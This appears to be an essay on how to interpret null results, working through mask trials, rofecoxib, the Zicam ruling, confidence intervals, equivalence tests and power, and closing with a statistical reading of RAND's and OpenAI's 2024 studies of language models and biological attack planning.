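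The public heard several versions of the review's findings. In their abstract, the reviewers wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference", but added that bias in the trials and low use of the masks made firm conclusions difficult. In the summary for lay readers, they called themselves "uncertain". Jefferson then told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence" that masks make any difference, and Bret Stephens quoted this in a *New York Times* column headed "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing". Scientific American collected other headlines, including "Masks Still Don't Work". NEJM Journal Watch told doctors that the review had reported masking "is not beneficial despite the authors' cautions".

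Few American mask mandates were still in force by then, so the review mainly affected what people believed about rules that had already ended. Stephens wanted the experts who had supported those rules to apologize.

Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, responded that March in its *Statement on ‘Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses’ review* (2023). She called the claim that masks don't work "an inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She said the review had asked whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, the results were inconclusive, and the trials could not show whether wearing a mask protects the wearer. She apologized for the wording of the lay summary and said Cochrane hoped to change it and the abstract.

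Jefferson and his supporters rejected this. In *Cochrane U-turn on masks*, Jefferson and Carl Heneghan accuse Soares-Weiser of undermining the review under pressure from the sociologist and *New York Times* writer Zeynep Tufekci. *The Cochrane Mask Fiasco* accuses Cochrane's leaders of meddling because they did not want people to say that evidence for masks is lacking. An article by Paul Thacker, which Jefferson and Heneghan (2024) republished, says the review found that masks have "little benefit" in stopping the spread of viruses. In June 2024, Cochrane decided that the proposed changes would not affect the review's scientific integrity and stopped asking for them, so the original wording stands.

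The stronger reading has some merit, whatever anyone's motives were. A government can recommend or require masks but cannot make everyone wear one properly, so trials of encouragement are close to what a minister needs to know about. If those trials were sound, the larger comparison also makes it unlikely that encouragement prevents more than about 16% of flu-like illness, which "inconclusive" doesn't convey. But preventing even 10% across a country could be worthwhile, and neither comparison rules that out. "Masks don't work" therefore misstates the evidence on encouragement. It is also a claim about what a mask does for someone who wears it, which is a different question.

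A later trial, published in the *BMJ* in 2024, came closer to answering that second question. Norwegian researchers randomly assigned 4,647 adults to wear or not wear surgical masks in public places for two weeks. In the mask group, 8.9% reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, which could have exaggerated the difference.

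### Rofecoxib and six heart attacks

Merck sold rofecoxib (Vioxx) as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. In the ADVANTAGE trial, published in October 2003, researchers gave either rofecoxib or naproxen to 5,557 patients with osteoarthritis for 12 weeks. Five patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with one on naproxen.

The p-value was above 0.2, and the investigators correctly reported that the difference was not statistically significant. But with only six heart attacks in the trial, the difference could have been significant only if all six had occurred in one group. If the drug multiplied the risk by 2.3, all six would occur in the drug group only about 11% of the time. The confidence interval for the ratio of risks between the two groups runs from about 0.6 to more than 200, so the trial provided almost no reassurance about the drug's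 effect on heart attacks.

Shaughnessy's summary for busy American family physicians did not mention heart attacks in its "bottom line", which was that patients on low-dose rofecoxib were less likely than those on high-dose naproxen to stop treatment because of side effects.

Rofecoxib remained on sale for almost another year. The sentence about six heart attacks can't have been the main reason, because doctors already had a much stronger warning. Mukherjee (2001) had drawn attention to VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients in which those on rofecoxib had 2.38 times the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events (interval 1.39 to 4.00). But VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen rather than a placebo, so the difference might have arisen because naproxen protected the heart, not because rofecoxib harmed it. A doctor who found that explanation plausible could easily have taken ADVANTAGE as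 further reassurance.

Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial in which 46 patients on the drug had serious clotting events such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with 26 on placebo. That year, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* pooled the randomized trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was already 2.30 (interval 1.22 to 4.33). A year later the total was 64, which AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* breaks down as 52 in patients on rofecoxib and 12 in the control groups. The pooled studies of naproxen suggested that it protects the heart only slightly, too little to explain the difference.

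ADVANTAGE was therefore published almost three years after the combined trials had crossed the usual threshold. Five against one was weak evidence of harm, and the investigators were right not to claim more. The mistake was to judge that result alone, when it was consistent with a danger that larger trials had already detected.

### Zicam at the Supreme Court

Some users of Zicam, a cold remedy that Matrixx Initiatives sold as a nasal spray, reported losing their sense of smell. Investors sued Matrixx for fraud because it had not disclosed the reports. The company replied that it did not have to, since there were too few to be statistically significant. The US Supreme Court voted 9–0 to let the suit proceed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011).

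OINDPnews' *US Supreme Court rules against Matrixx in Zicam case* (2011) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Court, called Matrixx's premise "flawed". Doctors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, act on other kinds of evidence as well, so a reasonable investor might too. The FDA had warned consumers against Zicam in 2009, five years after a news program first raised the concern.

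Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* quotes the Court as requiring "something more" than the mere existence of reports. The Court said this could come from the reports' source, content and context. A company may also stay silent unless its silence makes its other statements misleading. Matrixx had publicly called the link to loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading".

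Although the vote was unanimous, specialists in scientific evidence had objections. *The Mattrix* (2011), a post on a blog about forensic science and law, argues that the Court confused statistical significance with study design, since reports of this kind do not prove that a product caused the harm. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* criticizes the justices for not explaining how anyone could test a series of doctors' reports for significance. The reports had no comparison group, so they were not a null result. The Court ruled on what investors would want to know and left open whether Zicam damages the sense of smell. An official can still take from the ruling that "not statistically significant" is a poor reason to keep quiet about a possible danger, though it does not settle how much precaution a weak signal justifies.

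### Two meanings of "no evidence"

Jefferson said that there was no evidence for masks after researchers had tested them in trials. The World Health Organization used the same words about a question that nobody had studied. In April 2020, some governments were considering "immunity passports" for people who had recovered from COVID-19. The organization stated in an April 24 brief that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies "are protected from a second infection".

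The brief explained that no study had yet examined the question. That was a sensible objection to issuing passports, but many people could take its "no evidence" sentence to mean that recovery gave no protection. The next day the organization posted a clarification that it expected most infected people to develop antibodies that would provide some protection. Its experts based that view on other knowledge, and readers could not have learned of it from the words "no evidence".

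Altman and Bland's first question, whether anyone has looked, distinguishes the two uses. Even when someone has looked, finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

Parker and colleagues wrote "no evidence" both when they had looked fairly hard and when they had barely looked. They found "no evidence of a significant change in total accidents" after counting 645 crashes in Virginia and reviewing studies from other states. They also wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest" banning right turns on red wherever pedestrians have their own signal phase, based on watching several approaches in one city, Raleigh, and seeing no problems. In the same paragraph, they acknowledged that their Virginia data did not represent places where heavy traffic meets large numbers of pedestrians. Preusser and colleagues had to process 123,530 pedestrian accident records to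 find out how allowing right turns on red affected pedestrians.

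## Working out what a null result excludes

Anyone explaining a null result should work out which effects the study excludes before drafting the briefing. This involves deciding the smallest effect that matters, finding the confidence interval, comparing the two, and then checking whether the study could have shown an effect at all. Most of this needs only a calculator, but the last step requires reading how the researchers ran the study.

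### Step 1: Fix the smallest effect that matters

The decision-maker should specify the smallest effect that would change the decision, because a statistician has no special authority on how much harm or expense is acceptable. The statistician can help the decision-maker turn a vague worry into a number.

Sometimes costs alone can set the threshold. Suppose restricting the invented software tool would cost $5 million a year, 500 people attempt the task each year, and each success does $100,000 of damage. The restriction pays for itself if it prevents 50 successes, or 10 in every 100 attempts, so the official's threshold is 10 percentage points. If each success did $1 million of damage, the threshold would be 1 point. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* has a similar example from health. People will pay roughly $40 to $50 to avoid a day of eye irritation,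 so a treatment that costs $20 a year needs to prevent about half a day of irritation a year.

When an outcome is something people feel, researchers can estimate the smallest effect that matters by asking people whether they noticed a change. In one study that Lakens describes, people rated their mood on a five-point scale on two occasions and then said whether it had changed. The ratings of those who answered "a little" had moved by 0.26 to 0.28 points on average, so about 0.3 points is a reasonable minimum effect for a treatment meant to improve mood.

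Investigators often choose a medical trial's planned effect, or target difference, for feasibility. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA² guidance on choosing the target difference*, advise British researchers and funders to choose a difference that matters to at least one important group, such as patients, doctors, regulators or those who pay for care. Even a well-chosen target need not be the smallest difference that matters, because investigators may reasonably aim for a larger one if they think it realistic. Before using a trial's target to interpret a null result, the person writing the briefing should check the trial protocol for the reason behind it.

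Often nobody has set a threshold. It is best to ask the decision-maker, before they hear the result, whether they would act if the tool helped one extra person in a hundred, or five, or twenty. If they won't commit, the briefing can give the largest effect that the study hasn't ruled out and let them judge whether they could accept that possibility. In any case, Cook and colleagues describe the size of difference that a trial can rule out as a key question.

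Studies that repeat an earlier one can also fall back on a fixed rule. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn suggests using the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. For an original with 30 people in each group, that is 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If the new study excludes an effect that large, the original study was unlikely to detect any effect that remains possible. This tests the original claim fairly, but it doesn't show that the remaining effect is harmless.

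### Step 2: Find or compute the confidence interval

Most medical papers report a confidence interval, but some give only a separate interval for each group. The relevant interval is the one for the difference between the groups. If a paper omits it, anyone can compute an approximate one from the basic results.

For a difference between two averages, the 95% interval is

(*m*₁ − *m*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

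where *m* is each group's average, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of people in it. For a difference between two proportions, it is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p* is each group's success rate. In both formulas, the square root is the standard error. With six successes in 20 against three in 20, the difference is 0.15 and the standard error is 0.13, so the interval runs from 0.15 − 0.25 to 0.15 + 0.25, or from about 10 points worse to 40 points better.

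A reader can work out a 95% confidence interval from just an estimate and an exact p-value. Suppose a paper reports that a program raised attendance by 9 points, with a p-value of 0.30. That p-value puts the estimate 1.04 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 9 divided by 1.04, or 8.7 points. The interval then runs from about 8 points worse to 26 points better. If the paper gives only "p > 0.05", the reader has to go back to the counts.

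These formulas are unreliable in very small studies. Perera (2018), in *Evidence of Absence*, imagines a trial comparing a treatment that cures half of patients with one that cures none, with four patients in each group. Two patients recover in the first group and none in the second. The formula for proportions gives an interval from 1 to 99 points, which looks like a significant benefit, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.43. Newcombe's method, which many statistics packages include, is more accurate with small counts and gives a range from 10 points worse to 85 points better. For averages in small groups, the multiplier should be slightly larger than 1.96 (about 2.05 with 15 people in each group).

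### Step 3: Compare the interval with the threshold

The comparison supports one of three conclusions. If the whole interval lies below the smallest effect that matters, the study is evidence against an important effect. If the interval contains both zero and effects that matter, the result is inconclusive. If the interval excludes zero and contains effects that matter, the study has found an effect that may matter, though its true size could still be too small to act on. A null result normally supports only one of the first two conclusions, because its interval includes zero.

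The table applies these rules to the official who would restrict the tool if it added 10 points or more.

| 95% interval for the gain, in points | Statistically significant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | No | Evidence of no important effect |
| 1 to 4 | Yes | Evidence of no important effect |
| −10 to 40 | No | Inconclusive |
| 2 to 18 | Yes | An effect that may matter |

The official can ignore the lower end because making people worse at the task would not justify a restriction on the tool. Someone worried about changes in either direction would need a threshold on each side.

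A p-value doesn't show which effects a null result excludes. Suppose two nursing colleges each run a trial of a revision app and measure its effect on marks in an exam scored out of 100. Each college would buy the app if it added at least 5 marks on average. The standard deviation is 15 marks in both trials.

| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Students in each group | 25 | 400 |
| Average gain with the app | 3 marks | 0.75 marks |
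| Standard error | 4.24 | 1.06 |
| p-value | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | −5.5 to 11.5 | −1.3 to 2.8 |
| Verdict | Inconclusive | Evidence of no important effect |

The college with the large trial can drop the app. The other college has learned very little, since the app might raise marks by 11 or lower them by 5. Its estimate of 3 marks is below the threshold of 5, but the interval extends well past 5, so the true effect could still exceed the threshold. Kuhn gives a more extreme case, a study of blood donation and heart disease with an estimated risk ratio of exactly 1.0, meaning no effect, and an interval from 0.1 to 10, meaning the data would fit a tenfold change in risk in either direction.

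The same comparison resolves many apparent conflicts between studies. If one study has an interval for the risk ratio of 0.1 to 10 and another has 0.7 to 0.8, the results don't conflict, because every value in the second interval also lies in the first. The second study is far more precise, but a journalist could wrongly report that the first "found no effect" and the second contradicted it.

### Reversing the burden of proof

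The formal version of Step 3 is called an equivalence test. It checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is an effect at least as large as the smallest one that matters, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether they contradict the assumption that there is no effect.

The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. Δ is the smallest effect that matters, *d* is the observed difference and *SE* is the standard error. The researcher calculates (*d* + Δ)/*SE* to test whether the data exclude a loss of Δ or more, and (*d* − Δ)/*SE* to test whether they exclude a gain of Δ or more. At the usual 5% level in a large study, the first figure must be above about 1.65 and the second below about −1.65. In the colleges' large trial, the figures are 5.4 and −4.0, so the result passes easily. In the small trial, they are 1.9 and −0.5, so the result fails because it excludes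 a loss of 5 marks or more but not a gain of 5 or more.

Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, asks for a 95% interval instead in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The choice can decide a close case. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes two groups of 200 people whose average moods differ by 0.32 points, when half a point is the smallest difference that matters. The 90% interval for the difference lies just within half a point of zero, but the 95% interval extends to 0.53. The wider interval is safer where a mistake would be dangerous.

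A company that wants to hear "no significant difference" about its product can get that result from an ordinary test by testing very few people. An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption, so a study that small nearly always fails it. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, think equivalence tests often suit public health and regulation better, and they suspect that many researchers don't know they have a choice.

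Excluding smaller effects requires more participants. Suppose the invented tool has no effect, and 15% of people succeed with or without it. A study needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance that its 95% interval will exclude a 10-point gain. Halving the threshold to 5 points quadruples the number to about 800 per group, and a 1-point threshold requires about 20,000. If the tool has a small effect below the threshold, the study must be larger still. For severe harms, the threshold can be so low that no feasible experiment will exclude it. Anyone writing a briefing should say so instead of quietly raising the threshold.

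In a non-inferiority trial, the data have to exclude a loss larger than the agreed margin, but not a gain. EMA's earlier *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* (2005) warns that the term "non-inferiority" is misleading if taken literally, since a treatment can pass while being slightly inferior.

Past trials limit how large the margin can be. In an example from the EMA draft, earlier trials show that the old drug beats a placebo by between 10 and 16 points. If the new drug could be 10 points worse than the old one, it might be no better than a placebo, so 10 is the maximum margin. A margin of 4 would ensure that the new drug keeps at least 6 of those 10 points, if the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. Whether patients should accept even a 4-point loss is a separate, clinical judgment.

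### Choosing a margin to suit the conclusion

*You don't understand non-inferiority trials and neither do I*, a post on the medical blog First10EM, objects that researchers choose the margin arbitrarily. With a generous enough margin, almost any result counts as a success. The gain in the invented study of 40 people could be as large as 40 points, so someone who set the margin at 45 could present the result as evidence of no important effect.

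Practice in cancer research gives the objection some support. *A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* analyzed 285 trials. For outcomes measured as the time until an event such as death or relapse, margins ranged from a hazard ratio of 1.05 to 2.05, with a median of 1.29. With a margin of 2.05, a treatment could pass even if the data were compatible with nearly twice the rate of bad outcomes. Different diseases justify different margins, but researchers often give no reason for theirs. Althunian, de Boer and colleagues (2017) found no consensus on how to set a margin. Of 68 margins that trial investigators had based on something other than the established drug's record, 42 rested on expert opinion.

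The standard reply is that researchers must fix the margin before they see the data. The EMA draft strongly discourages setting or changing it afterwards, because it's hard to prove that the results did not influence the choice. When a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a difference that matters, the draft tells companies to say that they cannot demonstrate what the regulator wants, rather than invent an "arbitrary achievable margin".

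Fixing the margin in advance prevents only some of the abuse, because a company can still choose a generous margin before the trial. It helps if someone who doesn't profit from the result sets or approves the margin, and if the researchers publish the reasons for it. Publishing the full interval helps most, because any reader can then apply a different threshold. Someone who receives a finished study with no agreed threshold can still agree on one with the decision-maker before showing them the results, though this isn't equivalent to choosing it before the trial.

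### What power can add afterwards

People who defend or attack a null result often cite the study's power. Some power calculations are useful, but others only restate the p-value.

The useless calculation is observed power, the probability that the study would have reached significance if the true effect were the same as the one it found. Hoenig and Heisey found articles recommending power calculations after the experiment in 19 journals, at least two of which asked authors for them. They proved that, for a given test, the p-value determines the observed power. A p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values give less. A null result will therefore almost always have low observed power, whether the study had ten participants or ten thousand.

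The trials at the two colleges both have a p-value of 0.48, so both have an observed power of about 11%. A reader who relied on that figure would dismiss the large trial as underpowered, although it excludes any gain above 3 marks. The University of Texas teaching page *COMMON MISTEAKS* says that calculating power for the observed effect "misses the whole point" of asking what effect would matter in practice.

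Unlike observed power, power for a stated effect contains information that the p-value does not, because the effect used here, 5 marks, comes from the colleges' decision. If the app really added 5 marks, the small trial had about a 22% chance of a significant result and the large trial had more than a 99% chance. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) also warns against extending the criticism of observed power to every power calculation done after a study.

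The same reasoning in reverse gives the detectable effect, which is the effect size at which a study has a stated power, usually 80%, to produce a significant result. For a difference between averages, it is about 2.8 times the standard error. The colleges' trials had detectable effects of about 12 marks and 3 marks. In the invented study of 40 people, it was about 45 percentage points. To show an official how insensitive that study was, a writer can explain that the tool would have had to raise the success rate from 15% to 60% for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

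Hoenig and Heisey object to this use too, because readers tend to treat the detectable effect as an upper limit on the true one. In their example, the estimate is 2 and the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to 4.01. The study had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 4, so a reader might conclude that the true effect must be smaller, but the data don't exclude 4 because it lies inside the interval.

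They also point out a paradox. Two null results can have the same estimate and number of participants, but less variable data in one study than in the other. The less variable study has the lower p-value, so it offers more evidence against an effect of exactly zero. It also has the smaller detectable effect, which people who reason from power would count as stronger evidence *for* zero. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that an effect is absent. It matters less to an official who wants to exclude large effects, because the less variable study also has the lower upper limit.

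*“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), a commentary on their paper, defends the detectable effect as a decent rule of thumb but agrees that the confidence interval works better. That seems right, because power describes what a study was likely to find before anyone ran it, while the interval also uses what it found. *A power fallacy* (Wagenmakers, Verhagen and colleagues, 2015) makes the related point that a high-powered experiment can produce an uninformative result and a low-powered one an informative result. So low power is a reason to check the interval, but it isn't enough to dismiss the result.

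### When nobody succeeds

Some studies record no events, such as no deaths in a series of operations or no successes in a series of attempts. The formula for proportions is useless here because, if nobody succeeds in either group, it gives an interval from zero to zero, as though the study had established the answer exactly.

If an event has not happened in *n* attempts in a single group, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on its rate at about 3/*n*. After 0 successes in 30 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

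The rule comes from the chance of 30 failures in a row, which is (1 − *p*)³⁰ if each attempt has a chance *p* of success. This falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%, which the rule rounds to 10%, and is below 5% for any higher rate. Lower rates remain compatible with the data. At a true rate of 1%, for example, all 30 attempts would fail 74% of the time.

A low success rate per attempt can still be a problem when there are many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. An official who hears "nobody managed it in 30 tries" therefore needs to know how many tries to expect outside the study.

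The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that future attempts will resemble them. Suppose the 30 attempts came from three people who tried ten times each. If success depends mainly on the person, the study is closer to three attempts than to 30, and the upper limit for three is 63%. Attempts are also less independent when teams share notes or follow the same instructions. Future attempts may differ because attackers who fail can learn from the failure, find help or switch to another method, and a success rate from a fixed exercise doesn't cover that.

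The upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that using it to compare options can give incoherent answers. For example, an operation with no deaths in 30 patients would be assigned a risk of 10%, while one with a single death in 30 would be assigned the plain proportion, 3.3%, so the operation with a death would look safer. Multiplying several upper limits together makes the result even more pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such caution can make later decisions worse, and that analysts should use everything they know about the likely rate. That requires a prior, which raises the question of how far a null result should change someone's mind.

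### Step 4: Ask whether the study could have shown an effect

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the researchers gave patients the wrong dose or set a task that nobody could do, a large trial can produce a narrow interval around zero and still reveal very little about the treatment.

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A significant difference shows that the trial had this ability, but a null result could mean either that the treatment failed or that the trial could not have detected it working. Even well-run trials can lack assay sensitivity. According to the guidance, trials in depression, anxiety, angina and several other conditions regularly fail to show that established drugs beat a placebo, although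 many other trials have shown that the drugs work.

A study can lose sensitivity through a floor effect, in which the task is so hard that almost everyone fails, leaving little room to see a difference. Suppose that 1% of people can do a task unaided, that a tool doubles this to 2%, and that researchers test 200 people in each group. They might see four successes with the tool and two without it. The interval for the difference runs from about 1 point worse to 3 points better, so the result passes the official's 10-point test. But the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.4 to 11. When success is this rare, the reader should look at the ratio as well as the difference, and ask whether the task was harder than the real one, perhaps because of a short time limit. Scoring partial progress can help, since people may improve on the early stages without finishing. A ceiling effect is the opposite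 problem, in which nearly everyone succeeds or recovers anyway.

Participants may also barely use the treatment, as happened in the mask trials. If only 30% of people offered a tool open it, and the others gain nothing, an average gain of 5 points across the whole group means a gain of about 17 points among those who used it. A study that excludes anything above 5 points for the *offer* has therefore not excluded a 15-point benefit from *use*. The effect of use matters to someone worried about a determined attacker, because the attacker will open the tool.

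A study can miss a real effect because it enrolled the wrong people. The FDA guidance lists patients who respond poorly to the drug, and patients who were carelessly diagnosed and do not have the disease. In a study of a software tool, experts may already know everything they could learn from it, and complete beginners may be unable to act on good advice. A null result in either group would not rule out a large effect on people with moderate skill.

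Finally, the product may have changed. Regulators worry even about old drugs, because better general care can shrink the benefit seen in earlier trials. Software changes much faster, so a null result for one version is weak evidence about a more capable successor, however many people took part.

The best check is to include something already known to work. If a trial has a third group on an established drug that does better than the placebo group, the trial could detect an effect of that size. For safety studies, the FDA says that researchers should ordinarily include a treatment that causes the harm being studied, unless earlier studies of the same design have reliably detected it. In the invented study, a third group could work alongside an expert. If that group did no better than people working alone, the null result for the tool would be weak evidence that the tool doesn't help.

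Many studies have no such group, sometimes because including one would be expensive or unethical. Readers then have to rely on usage records, the success rate in the comparison group and the results of similar studies. They should also consider what the researchers stood to gain. According to the FDA guidance, investigators who hope to show a difference have a strong reason to run a careful trial, because most mistakes would hide it. That reason is weaker when they hope to find no difference, as when a company tests whether its own product is dangerous. Sloppy work will then tend to produce the result the company wants.

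## Two 2024 studies of language models and attack planning

Within a week of each other in January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment on whether language models help people plan a biological attack. Both tested 2023 models that developers have since replaced, so neither result can guide a decision about today's systems. The studies are still useful examples because journalists and at least one government agency drew firm conclusions from them, and anyone can check those conclusions against the published numbers.

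### RAND's twelve teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 45 researchers from RAND and the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific to play attackers in teams of three. The main comparison involved 12 of these teams and four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, identified in the paper only as A for one team and B for the other. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

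Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score combined biological and operational ratings in a way that penalized plans weak on either.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
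| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points lower than the four without one. The p-value was 0.64. Mouton and colleagues reported no confidence interval for this result, but the 12 scores are enough to calculate one.

The standard deviation is 0.583 for the four internet-only teams and 0.995 for the other eight. The standard error of the difference is √(0.583²/4 + 0.995²/8), or about 0.46. Welch's method allows one group to vary more than the other, and with so few teams it uses a multiplier of about 2.25 instead of the usual 1.96. The 95% interval is −0.22 plus or minus 1.03, or about −1.25 to +0.80. The same method reproduces the published p-value, so RAND probably used it.

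A second calculation compares each internet-only team with just the two teams that had the same scenario. Its interval is slightly wider, from about −1.4 to +1.0, because it relies on only four differences.

The researchers did not specify the smallest effect that would matter. The result could somewhat reassure an official who would worry only about a gain of more than a point, but it is inconclusive for one who would worry about half a point. By the likelihood ratio that Perneger and Gayet-Ageron applied to medical trials, the scores are about three times as likely with no effect as with a half-point gain, which is mild evidence of no effect at best.

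Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, so the study had only about 50% power to detect a true gain of that size. It had the usual 80% power only for true gains of about 1.4 points or more.

They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. At 80% power, it would take about 33 times as many teams, or roughly 400 teams with 1,200 people in total. Ruling out a half-point gain would take fewer teams. If the models had no effect, about 80 would give an 80% chance of an interval that ends below half a point, but that is still almost seven times as many as RAND had.

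Averaging the two models together also hides something. The intervals in the next table come from the same method.

| Compared with internet only | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, overall score | −0.22 | −1.25 to +0.80 | 0.64 |
| Model A, overall score | +0.12 | −1.8 to +2.0 | 0.87 |
| Model B, overall score | −0.56 | −1.6 to +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Model A, operational score | +0.88 | −0.5 to +2.3 | 0.14 |

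An attacker can choose the more helpful model, so an official should care more about that model's result than about the average of the two. The study could not exclude a gain of nearly two points for model A. The operational score in the last row looks even more worrying, but it is the most favorable of several comparisons, and the same teams did worse than the internet-only teams on biology. Mouton and colleagues say the operational gain may be due to chance, which is reasonable. The study neither establishes that gain nor rules it out.

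### Beyond the "capability frontier"

The first key finding on the report's opening page is that planning a biological attack lies beyond the models' "capability frontier as assistive tools". The phrase comes from research on office work. In one study that Mouton and colleagues cite, consultants with a language model produced results over 40% better on tasks within the model's abilities, but were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer on a task outside them. Mouton and colleagues suggest that something similar might explain why their teams scored slightly lower with a model, but the difference of 0.22 points is well within the range of chance and may not reflect a real effect.

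The scores alone cannot support the frontier claim, because the interval includes gains of up to 0.8 points. They do show that no team, with or without a model, wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory, which required a score of at least 7. A gain of 0.8 would raise the internet-only average to 4.3, still in the range the experts defined as having multiple flaws. An adviser could fairly tell an official that neither group planned well, and that the study was too small to show whether the models helped a little.

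The researchers also read the teams' conversations with the models and found nothing that gave a meaningful advantage over the internet. The most troubling answers mostly repeated public information. This evidence doesn't depend on the number of teams, and it probably deserves more weight than the p-value. But it mainly shows that the models offered little new information. A model could also help by finding and organizing public information faster, and one team said that model A "just saves time".

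Mouton and colleagues are more careful in the body of the report than on its first page. They write that the lack of significance may be due to the small sample, and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They add that the experiment could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous, because the participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers or the setup may have kept anyone from writing a good plan. In drug-trial terms, the study may have lacked assay sensitivity.

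Another problem was that Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, and most teams using it went back to ordinary searching. Model B refused less often, but its users spent time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without safeguards or models trained further for attack planning, so their result applies least to an attacker who has such a model.

Differences between teams may have mattered more than the models. In scenario 3 the researchers added three teams, all with access to a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third had people who knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That team started late. Four experts judged its plan instead of eight, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores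 by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credit the team's success to careful reading of published research, not to the model.

With a spread that wide and only four teams in the comparison group, one unusual team can change the result. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and the researchers suspect it underperformed. If so, it lowered the comparison group's average and made the models look better than they were. Mouton and colleagues want future studies to use more teams, with more similar skills and starting information.

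### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams, for hours instead of weeks. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Participants answered five research questions, typically spending 20 to 30 minutes on each. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

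On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were higher by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. There was no clear benefit in how innovative the graders rated the answers, how long each task took or how hard participants found it. None of the differences was statistically significant.

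Either expertise or the version of the model could explain why the experts gained more than the students. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI used a better design for that later model, randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the ordinary model or a research version.

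OpenAI summarized its result as "at most a mild uplift". "At most" should describe the upper end of an interval, but 0.88 points is only the estimate for experts. OpenAI wrote that the study could detect only very large effects. It also said that nobody yet knew what size of gain would be dangerous, so there was no agreed threshold for calling a gain "mild".

Like RAND's experiment, this one had features that could have hidden an effect. Anyone who missed an early step got no accuracy credit for later steps, so a participant with most of the right information could score as badly as one with none. On four of the five tasks, very few people scored 9 or 10. Some participants who had the model never used it. The researchers switched off the model's browsing and data analysis tools for security.

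### Why correcting for many comparisons matters

Whether OpenAI's result was null depends on a statistical adjustment for running many tests. If a tool has no effect, a single test at the 0.05 threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 50 independent tests have a 92% chance of producing at least one. Reporting only the tests that found an effect would therefore be misleading.

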